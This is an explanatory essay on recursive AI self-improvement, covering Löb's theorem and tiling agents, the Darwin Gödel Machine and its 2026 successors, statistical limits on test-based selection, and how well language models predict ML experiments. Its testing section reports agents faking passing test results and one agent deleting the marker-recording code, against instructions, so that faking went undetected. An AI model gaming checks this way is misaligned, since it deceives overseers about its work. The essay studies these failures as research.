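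The machine can also learn from experience. One of its instructions adds the current contents of part of its memory, including inputs from outside, to the proof as a theorem. Schmidhuber allows this because it lets the machine use what it observes, and because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. The second reason is the objection to premise 4, which holds that reasoning takes fewer resources than running a program, and Schmidhuber raises it even though his own machine relies on proofs. He also expects that the machine may rewrite its solver to carry out experiments, if it can prove that the knowledge is likely to be worth the resources used. He says that proofs replace slow tests "whenever this is possible", which is a weaker claim than rhollerith's.

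### Löb's theorem

A system that rewrites itself repeatedly has to trust versions of itself that can find proofs it can't. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes this difficult.

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □S for the statement "T contains a proof of S". Then □S → S means that if T contains a proof of S, S is true. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. So T can prove that its proofs of S are reliable only when it can prove S anyway, although one would expect it to be able to do this for every statement S.

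The argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → S ("if this sentence has a proof, then S"). Gödel had shown how to build such sentences.

1. If T proves L, then it proves □L → S, because that is what L amounts to. It also proves □L, because anyone can check the proof of L step by step. Together these give a proof of S. T can formalise this reasoning, so T proves □L → □S.
2. Suppose T also proves □S → S. Then it proves □L → S.
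3. That is L again, so T has proved L.
4. Having proved L, T also proves □L, and step 2 then yields S.

If S is the statement 0 = 1, then □S → S means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved in T that an action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but finds proofs much faster. The AI can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it would have to find all the proofs itself. It needs the general principle that *if there is a proof in T that an action is safe, the action is safe*. But if T proved this principle for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including erasing the safety check. A useful theory therefore doesn't prove the principle,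 so the AI can't approve a successor that uses the same rule and theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. They called agents *tiling* if they do approve successors of their own kind, because such agents repeat like tiles on a floor.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing principle as an axiom. The resulting stronger theory, T₁, proves that proofs in T are reliable, so an AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But T₁ doesn't prove that its own proofs are reliable, so the successor has to use the weaker theory. Adding such axioms a thousand times before the first rewrite would allow a thousand rewrites, but the system would lose logical strength each time it became more intelligent.

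Abandoning the restriction altogether would be dangerous, as MIRI researchers show with an example they call the *procrastination paradox*. An AI has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed, but it prefers to put this off. It can leave the job to a successor that has the same goal and will delay only if it has a proof that a later version will press the button. If the AI trusts all such proofs, it can conclude that the button will get pressed, so it does nothing today. The successor reasons the same way tomorrow, and the button never gets pressed. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of circular trust.

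The tiling paper found ways to avoid the obstacle in simple cases. One uses a theory with a constant κ, an unspecified whole number that measures how much trust is left. Whatever the successor proves about κ, its predecessor accepts for κ − 1. Because κ has no particular value, both can use the same theory, although trust still falls by one step at each handover. The drawback is that this works only for goals such as "no disaster within the next κ steps". Researchers in the same group also found an infinite chain of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to trust a proof of some statements, such as "no disaster ever happens". If a disaster did happen in a world that a theory T describes completely, T could prove that it happens, so a consistent T can't also prove that it never does.

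Designers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker fixed. Every new version must come with a proof that it will act safely until the next replacement and will leave the checker in place. Anyone who trusts the checker's axioms can then conclude that every version is safe, however many there are. The system can't prove this general conclusion itself, but it doesn't need to. The fixed checker resembles the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's plan for guaranteed safe AI. The method works if safety means that each version avoids certain actions while it runs, but not for a goal like the Gödel machine's total reward over a whole life, which depends on what all the later versions do.

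Löb's theorem is a problem for both sides of the Gödel machine's target theorem. To know what it would gain or lose by continuing to search, the machine has to estimate the value of rewrites that it will make only after finding proofs. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and remarks that people would be no better off. Because of Löb's theorem, though, the ignored improvements may include most of the interesting ones. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule for switching was "underspecified", and said that his own paper also left the corresponding problem unsolved for agents with limited computing power.

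### Trusting a smarter successor

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) Fallenstein and Soares called this *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they could predict that it would play to win. Similarly, an agent considering a successor has to reason about the successor's goals and methods without knowing its choices, so the agent has to rely on premise 1, that only a few properties matter.

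The theory was very far from any real AI, and critics thought it might remain so. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why this model of self-improvement should be more relevant than countless others, such as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky defended the theory by arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about chess and has no hope of building a chess program that works on a real computer.

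Logicians have since proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the obstacle does not depend on unlimited computing power. The theorem also implies that two programs will both cooperate if they can read each other's code and each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Programs can therefore sometimes rely on each other's reasoning about one particular decision, even where general trust is impossible.

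A more promising way out is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve their own successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It concentrates on *updateless* agents, which choose a policy for all possible observations in advance instead of deciding afresh after each one. Logical inductors, the market-like reasoners of the previous section, also trust their later selves in a weak sense. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90 per cent, a logical inductor comes to assign it roughly 90 per cent or more today. This holds only in the long run, and nobody knows how long that is.

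Without certainty, small risks again accumulate over many rewrites, which is the problem that made proof attractive. If each version is 99.9 per cent sure of its successor, the chance that all n rewrites are sound still falls as (1 − p)^n, where p is the 0.1 per cent doubt at each step, unless those doubts are mostly about the same thing. The later work has removed the purely logical obstacle for some idealised agents, but it hasn't produced a method by which a real system could certify a thousand rewrites in a row.

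### Systems that have tried

No known system has substantially improved itself by the Gödel machine's method. In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical and that no working software existed. He distinguished systems that search for provably better code from systems that design and test their own replacement as an engineer would. He also mentioned the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who held that a system has to reprogram itself by experiment because proofs of correctness aren't tractable.

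Optimising compilers come closest to an exception. They make other programs faster by applying rules that should leave the programs' results unchanged, and they can be applied to their own code. If the rules are right, no test is needed to show that the new version does the same job. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that gets perhaps 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent the second, and soon stops improving. Changes that preserve a program's results are the easiest to justify by reasoning, but they can only make it run faster or use fewer resources.

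Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, list four systems named after the Gödel machine, including the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, but find that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical checks. They add that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

Their paper, from July 2026, tries to reconnect language models to Schmidhuber's design. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that a system crosses it by *introspection*, which they define as simulating its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults.

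The mathematics comes from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, which says that for every computable way f of transforming program texts, some program e behaves exactly like its transformed version, f(e). If f turns any text into a program that simulates that text for a fixed number of steps, the theorem guarantees a program that simulates itself. If f also evaluates the simulation and modifies the text accordingly, the result is a program that examines and rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues show that such a program can reach any other program by successive changes, and that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. With suitable choices for the evaluating and modifying parts, the self-rewriting program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same optimality.

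That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the optimality comes from the proof requirement. A program has it only if someone builds that requirement into the evaluating part, along with axioms about the world. A program that evaluates itself with a set of test problems has no such guarantee. Kleene's theorem also supplies only the easy part of introspection, which is access to one's own text. A one-line program can print its own text without understanding it, and a language model with a file of its own weights would be in much the same position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish introspection in any actual model, that the threshold is a conjecture, and that present models have only "quasi-introspection".

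Their evidence that self-improvement stalls below the threshold is rather old for 2026. It includes findings from 2023 and 2024 that models stopped improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers, and often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Those models were much weaker than today's, and they were revising answers, not redesigning a model. The evidence would be more convincing if a system with poor access to its own workings stalled while an otherwise similar system with good access kept improving.

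The paper nevertheless supports Cannell in the dispute with rhollerith. A system that introspects in this sense learns about a rewrite by running a copy of itself, and simulating a million steps of its own operation takes at least about a million steps. If Zhang and colleagues are right that this ability is necessary, a self-improving system would depend on simulation in the case where Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber most wanted proof.

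### What a system could prove about its successor

A system's own successors look like the easiest to reason about among the things that premise 5 adds to ordinary programs. They are software, and the system has a complete description of any successor it designs.

A proof is enough for some changes. A system could prove that a new version of a subroutine gives the same results as the old one, but faster, that it never exceeds its allotted memory, or that it leaves a fixed checker in place. In Hoare logic, these are all postconditions that someone can write down. AI systems already prove similar properties of small programs, and a superintelligence could presumably do so for large ones.

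But an intelligence explosion needs successors that are better at science, engineering and designing AI, and how good a program is at those things depends partly on the world. If the successor is a neural network trained by a new method, the system can know every weight and still have no proof of how well the network will design a drug. It could test the successor on problems with known answers, or avoid that test by predicting the result from those of earlier networks.

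Even where proofs are available, the argument from accumulating error doesn't directly support rhollerith's claim that tests would become obsolete. Its conclusion is that tests aren't sufficient for the most dangerous rewrites, whereas rhollerith's claim requires them to be unnecessary. A cautious system that accepted Yudkowsky's argument might well demand a proof and still test the new version to check the axioms.

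A superintelligence might also decline to rewrite itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has reason not to build a successor if it understands the danger of the successor having different goals and doesn't know how to give it the right ones. Much depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: to improve themselves, to recognise this danger, and to align an improved version. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, but allows that some systems may be able to improve themselves before they can recognise the danger. Those systems would have no reason to wait for a proof.

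## Rewriting oneself by trial and selection

Existing systems that rewrite themselves choose which changes to keep by testing them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a self-rewriting program but dropped his requirement of proof, which they considered impossible to meet in practice for most changes. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps a program that repairs software depends on how the program's language model responds to it, and nobody can deduce that from the tool's code.

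### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The machine improves a *coding agent*, a program through which a language model reads, edits and runs code. The language model never changes. The machine rewrites only the program around it, which contains the model's instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. One round goes like this:

1. *Archive.* The machine keeps every working agent it has produced, starting with a single simple one.
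2. *Choice of parent.* It picks an agent at random, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

   1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent with no offspring that solves a fifth of its tasks has a weight of about 0.05, so the machine still picks it as a parent occasionally. A second language model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The new agent tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to 200. The machine adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

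The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a *benchmark* (a standard set of test problems) built from real faults in Python software. An agent solves a task if its repair passes tests it can't see. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks in the subset used, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. It had gained a tool that replaced a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and it made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The run took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars.

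Nearly half of the rewrites produced an agent that could no longer edit code. A machine with only one copy of itself could not recover from such a failure, but here it wasted only a few test tasks. The result also depended on the archive. When the researchers removed it and always rewrote the latest working agent, the best score was 23.0 per cent. When the original agent made all the changes, so that the agent doing the rewriting never got better at it, the best score was 39.0 per cent.

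Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A machine that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them, so an agent's score is an imperfect guide to what its descendants will achieve.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) tested how well the measures used to choose which agent to rewrite predict that agent's long-term value as an ancestor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants 40 of 120, while agent B has solved 24 of 60 and its descendants 66 of 120. A has the better score of its own, but B's family has solved 90 of 180 tasks and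 A's only 70, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually rewrite B. Pooling raised the correlation to 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on another. The best agent solved 56.67 per cent of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and the search took less than half the processor time that the Darwin Gödel Machine needed.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a machine with perfect knowledge of every agent's value as an ancestor could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that only the final agent matters, and that tests are repeatable. But Schmidhuber wanted proofs mainly because a machine with a single life can't repeat its tests, and the theorem excludes that case. Pooling also can't help with a new agent that has no descendants yet. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a wider form of this difficulty, in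 which a fixed test can't detect the value of a new concept that will be useful only in tasks nobody can state yet.

Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared in 2026. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents also edit the procedure that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the original. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares records before proposing a change, using either one agent's records on several tasks or two agents' records on the same task. Its best agent solved 78.3 per cent of the 60-task subset, compared with 73.3 per cent for the Huxley method with the same number of tests, a lead of only three tasks. Most of that score came from a newer language model, since the first agent already solved 68.3 per cent. The gain was much larger on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, where the score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent.

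In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed tests become too easy or get gamed, so the tests should improve along with the agents. In their system, an AI reviewer grades the agents' code for a period, after which a rival can replace it only by doing better on a separate set of code changes known to be good or bad. If the reviewer is replaced, the system discards its grades. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks that the search had never used. The same search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8 per cent with a standard agent program. The more capable system therefore added a layer of testing, to check the reviewers as well as the agents.

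### A budget for mistakes

Any system that selects by test results can adopt a useless change through luck. If each of 20 useless changes has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed a compromise between proof and ordinary testing, which they later revised. The designers choose a budget δ, the highest chance they will tolerate of *ever* adopting a change that is no improvement. One way to divide it is to give attempt number k the share

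α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares of the first n attempts add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than δ.

Before it sees any evidence, the machine freezes the old and new versions and sets aside α_k, the share for this attempt. Both versions then try the same freshly drawn tasks. Let W be the number of tasks that only the new version solves, and L the number that only the old version solves. If the two versions were equally good, each of these W + L tasks would be like a fair coin toss. The machine calculates p, the probability of at least W heads in W + L tosses, and adopts the change only if p is at most α_k.

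With a budget of 5 per cent, three attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Share of the budget | Only new solves : only old solves | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 9 : 1 | 1.07% | adopt |
| 2 | 0.83% | 9 : 1 | 1.07% | reject |
| 3 | 0.42% | 10 : 0 | 0.10% | adopt |

A 9 to 1 result is strong enough on the first attempt but not on the second. The rejected attempt still uses up its share, which leaves 1.25 per cent for all later attempts combined.

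Wu and colleagues offer a practical way to limit the small risks that accumulate over many rewrites. They demand stronger evidence at each attempt, so that the permitted chance of a mistake keeps shrinking. They tried the method on a program that classifies images. On the test images, the first proposed version corrected 3,941 of the old version's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the machine adopted it. The second corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, and the machine rejected it, although it had looked slightly better in a preliminary test.

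The guarantee requires a lot of testing. In 76.5 per cent of one set of 2,000 simulated sequences, a rule based on quick tests alone adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. The budgeted rule adopted none, but it used almost nine times as many test runs. A plain 5 per cent threshold on every attempt also adopted none and used slightly fewer test runs than the budgeted rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the budget itself was useful.

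Small improvements take an especially large number of tests to confirm. By a formula in the paper, about 240,000 paired tests are enough to give a one-point improvement a 90 per cent chance of acceptance on the first attempt, and about 500,000 are enough on the hundredth. Wu and colleagues also proved that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, a machine that follows such a rule will adopt only finitely many changes. To keep improving forever, it would need ever stronger tests or some other source of evidence.

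The method also depends on a part of the system that the machine can't rewrite. This part runs the tests and tracks the budget, and it has the same role as the fixed proof checker in the previous section. The guarantee covers only the score that the designers chose. It limits how often the machine adopts a change that doesn't raise this score, but not how much damage one bad change could do.

### What finite data can support

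Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, asked when a system that keeps modifying itself can still generalise from finite data. Under a standard guarantee, a learner that doesn't modify itself will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule available to it, provided it has enough examples, whatever their source. The number it needs depends on its *capacity*, which can be measured as the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. The guarantee still holds for a self-modifying system if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the rules, taken together, that the system could ever reach.

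A learner might sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can label any d + 1 different numbers in every possible way. A learner that uses degree 19 can therefore fit 20 examples perfectly, even if someone assigned the classes by tossing a coin. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, its capacity can grow without limit, and no fixed number of examples will be enough. Under the paper's proposed rule, the system may adopt a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

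The machine in this theory adopts a change only after formally proving that the change immediately raises its utility. Proof doesn't prevent the failure, because the machine can correctly prove that a change improves its score on the data it has even when that score is misleading. Schmidhuber's machine is less exposed to this problem because it pursues long-term reward, but it too would need axioms that connect present data to future cases.

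The theorem is about the worst case, so a system that loses the guarantee may still do well on the data it receives in practice. Large neural networks often do, despite having enough capacity to memorise their training examples. Although the theorem is only weak evidence that self-modifying systems will fail, it is a reason to test them on new data.

### How the tests mislead

Even a system with fixed capacity can overfit a benchmark. Suppose 80 agents each have an even chance of solving any task. On a 60-task test, the top scorer will typically solve about 39, or 65 per cent, and look much better than the rest, even though all the agents are equally good. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing its leading agents on more tasks. The agent it developed on SWE-bench also improved on another benchmark, Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.2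 per cent for the first agent.

Liu and colleagues found a worse case when they ran the Huxley method on Polyglot. The agent's Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, but its score on tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro fell from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent. The agent produced by their own method improved on both, reaching 26.7 per cent on the harder tasks. How much a system overfits therefore depends partly on how it searches, and the researchers could see this difference only by testing the agents on unfamiliar tasks.

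Agents can also cheat. The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out passing test results without running any tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the machine the goal of stopping this. The program inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and a checking function counted it as faking if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the faking could continue undetected. Another agent reduced the faking without tampering with the check and got a lower score.

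The agents couldn't see the checking function, and the researchers found that this kind of cheating was more common when the function was visible. Hiding the test is a natural defence. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), which is about scoring code edits before they run, mentions a system, AIDE², that modifies itself and keeps each change only after a hidden evaluation. But a more intelligent agent might guess what a hidden test measures, so tests may become less reliable as the systems being tested become more capable. This is a better argument for rhollerith than any he made in 2010. A sound proof checker doesn't have this weakness, although an agent could still exploit a bad specification.

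### Safety lost between rounds

A change can also pass a sound test and become dangerous later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied programs that must check whether a user has permission before they act. The first version of each program was correct but slow, because it checked before every action. Language models then rewrote the programs over several rounds to make them faster. Typically, a rewritten program remembered that a user had permission and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. Programs with this change passed every test.

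After four rounds, the researchers introduced a rule that let someone else withdraw a user's permission without changing that number. Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then took unauthorised actions, while the slow originals remained correct. The models soon fixed the unsafe programs when they kept editing the current versions and only those that passed the new tests were allowed to run.

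The researchers then ran 48 histories with archives, using selection methods from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 of them, the unsafe program stayed in use until the end of the 100-round run, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs still had the high scores they had earned under the old tests. When the researchers retested the stored programs, they could select one that was correct by the updated tests in all 48 histories. Independent tests with new combinations of events still found unauthorised actions in 6 of the 48.

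Even with updated tests, the system needs a plan for when every candidate fails. When that happened, some of the systems kept running the current program, even though it had just failed too. In 14 such cases, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original always did. The original was still correct in those cases, but a change in the rules can make it unsafe too, so the researchers recommend returning only to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there is none. In a separate study of 288 starting conditions, all programs under this rule ended up correct and used over 43 per cent fewer resources to run than the originals, not counting the tests.

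Proof alone would not have prevented the original failure. Someone could have proved the faster program correct by assuming that every withdrawal of permission changes the version number, and the new rule made that assumption false. Schmidhuber's robot, which had proved that it could stop looking for fuel depots, made the same kind of mistake. But a proof would have stated the assumption explicitly, so when the rule changed, a system could have looked up which programs relied on the assumption instead of testing the whole archive again.

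### Two readings of the record

Critics of the obsolescence claim see these systems as evidence that deduction is the wrong tool for self-improvement. The designers knew the Gödel machine and named their systems after it, and Schmidhuber himself worked on one of them, but they gave up proof because they couldn't prove what they wanted to know.

Defenders of the claim can answer that none of these systems is a superintelligence. Rhollerith expected human designers to go on testing, and people designed the search procedures, the benchmarks and the language models in these experiments. On his view, we should expect to see testing before an intelligence explosion. Defenders can also cite the cheating and the outdated scores as reasons a superintelligence would want something better than tests.

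This answer defends the claim about what happens after an intelligence explosion, but not the idea that one could begin without tests. If the first self-improving systems resemble these, their early rounds will depend on test results, which can take weeks to produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run took two weeks.

The timing also gives the critics' reading some support. AI systems became far better at writing correctness proofs between 2025 and 2026. If a lack of skill at proof were the main obstacle, designers should have started using proofs to decide whether to keep at least some rewrites. The 2026 successors described above still use tests for this. One year is too short to settle the question, but better proof-writing alone doesn't let designers predict how a neural network will respond to a new tool.

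## Can AI systems predict experiments well enough to skip them?

The self-rewriting systems in the previous section rely on tests when they can't get a proof, but skipping a test doesn't require a proof. Experienced engineers drop many ideas untried because they expect them to fail, and they are right often enough to save time. If an AI system could predict a trial's results almost as well as the trial measures them, reasoning about the trial would take fewer resources than running it, as premise 4 requires, even without a proof.

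In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how well AI systems can predict the results of experiments. They mostly used machine learning experiments, which leave exact records and are also the experiments an intelligence explosion would need first.

### Predicting what one change will do

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took eight tasks from old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs and estimating taxi fares in New York, for *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They started each task with a working program of middling quality. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two more changes to each of the four new programs, and tested all twelve. Three models did this on every task, which gave 288 changes. For half of them, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would worsen the score, so that the results would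 include both better and worse scores. After dropping failed runs and unusable predictions, they analysed 269 changes.

Five leading models then predicted the score after each change. The researchers gave them the task, the old program with its score, the idea, and the exact code edits. To put all the tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task.

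| Model | R² | Right direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results. It is 1 if the predictions fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against the results, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. The best model's R² of 0.49 means that its predictions explain about half of the variance in the results.

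The last column follows from R² if ideas and predictions both follow bell curves. Suppose a researcher has 16 ideas. The best of them is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than the average idea. The idea with the highest prediction also leads by 1.77 standard deviations on the scale of predictions, but the share of that lead that carries over to the real result equals the correlation, which for Opus 5.5 is √0.49 = 0.7. So if the researcher runs only the idea that Opus 5.5 rates highest, she can expect it to be 1.24 standard deviations better than average, which is 70 per cent of the best idea's lead. A rather inaccurate predictor can therefore find most of the gain with one run instead of 16. The 70 per cent share is the same for any number of ideas.

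All five models underestimated large effects. When a change really improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. This is less of a fault than it sounds, because any forecaster who is unsure should predict less extreme results than those that occur. Read in the other direction, the same figures even suggest that the model was slightly too bold: when it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averaged about 0.8. (The slopes of the two lines of best fit multiply to R², and 0.49/0.61 is about 0.8.)

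More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, which raises its expected share of the best idea's gain from 59 to 70 per cent. But its accuracy varied between tasks, from 0.94 on recognising abusive comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. To worsen the score in one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in part of the program. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

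Each experiment ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half is chance. The experiments also lasted at most 15 minutes, and the models might not predict the results of weeks-long training runs as well. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which ideas to test but can't yet replace testing them.

Human researchers aren't very good at predicting experiments either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on GPT-4.1 that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on standard tests. For ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time, far more often than the 25 experts recruited for the study. Choosing from a longer list is harder. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found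 that a model which picked the better of two programs about 61 per cent of the time picked the best of a larger group only 31 per cent of the time.

### What the predictors learn from past runs

The models in the study by Bansal and colleagues had no records of earlier experiments on the same task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, supplied such records and found that the records mattered more than additional reasoning. They collected 2,653 experiments, which had taken 171,862 hours on H100s, a common chip for training AI. They scored the predictions by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the predicted order of the results is exactly right and around 0 if it is no better than chance.

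When predicting the results of changes to the training of one small language model, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.609 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.648 at its highest. With records of earlier experiments on the small model, it scored 0.892 at the lowest setting. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 language models, and the worst of them with records did better than the best without. The records also helped with choosing which experiments to run. When the predictor picked three out of 16, the gain it lost by missing the best one was 58 per cent smaller on average with the records than without.

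Records from other small language models also helped, though less, raising the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But copying old results without understanding them can mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights, would improve the model Nanochat because similar changes had improved other models. Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 on the researchers' scale. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

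Two other studies suggest that past results help models predict new ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained small models on the outcomes of published research, and they matched or beat frontier models at comparing ideas. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs cut its error by 39 per cent. Letting the models write and run analysis code and search the literature made little difference, though it cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer.

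As with AlphaFold, the predictors' knowledge comes largely from experiments that somebody ran, but one recorded run can improve any number of later predictions.

### Skipping runs and stopping them early

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine-learning tasks, and on each program's output. For new programs on the same tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best larger model without this training. On three unfamiliar tasks, the small model's predictions matched 53.3 per cent of the time.

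Much of this skill is finding bugs, because more than half of the training programs had crashed. The model predicted every syntax error, which a compiler would also have caught. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

Ko and colleagues then let an agent skip a run when the model was confident in its prediction. This cut running time by 30 to 40 per cent, with results about as good as before. The time saved came mainly from programs that nobody would have used, because the agent still ran every program that the model predicted would set a new best score. This ensured that no program was submitted without a real measurement.

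Stopping a run early is less risky than skipping it. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the first fifth of each run in groups of comparable training runs, and the model chose one run per group to continue. In the initial training of language models, the final result was almost as good as the best in the group, and the procedure used about two thirds less computing than finishing every run. In later stages of training, choosing runs by the model's forecasts worked no better than continuing whichever run was ahead. No method reliably recognised runs that would fail, which Zhao and colleagues call the "neural halting problem", by loose analogy with Turing's halting problem.

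A simple curve-fitting program with no description of the experiments forecast smooth curves almost as well as the language models did, so forecasting them well takes little understanding of the experiment. One experiment by Zhao and colleagues did require understanding. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in a code change, which froze part of the network after the first fifth of the run, the only part the language models saw. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 named the better network in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. All 36 pairs tested the same change under different settings, though, so this is closer to one impressive prediction than to 36 separate ones.

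Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, compared reasoning with small trials directly. Their research agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 tasks. At each step it wrote up to 15 candidate programs but ran only one in full. Its average score, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result, depended on how it chose:

| How the agent chose | Score |
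|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning | 0.711 |
| By reasoning, after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate, with the extra time free | 0.748 |

Reasoning alone achieved about 40 per cent of the possible improvement, and pilot experiments raised this to 70 per cent, even though the pilots used part of the 24 hours. A more intelligent model than the mid-sized one in this study might get more from reasoning alone. But it would also design better pilots, so it isn't obvious that it would stop using them.

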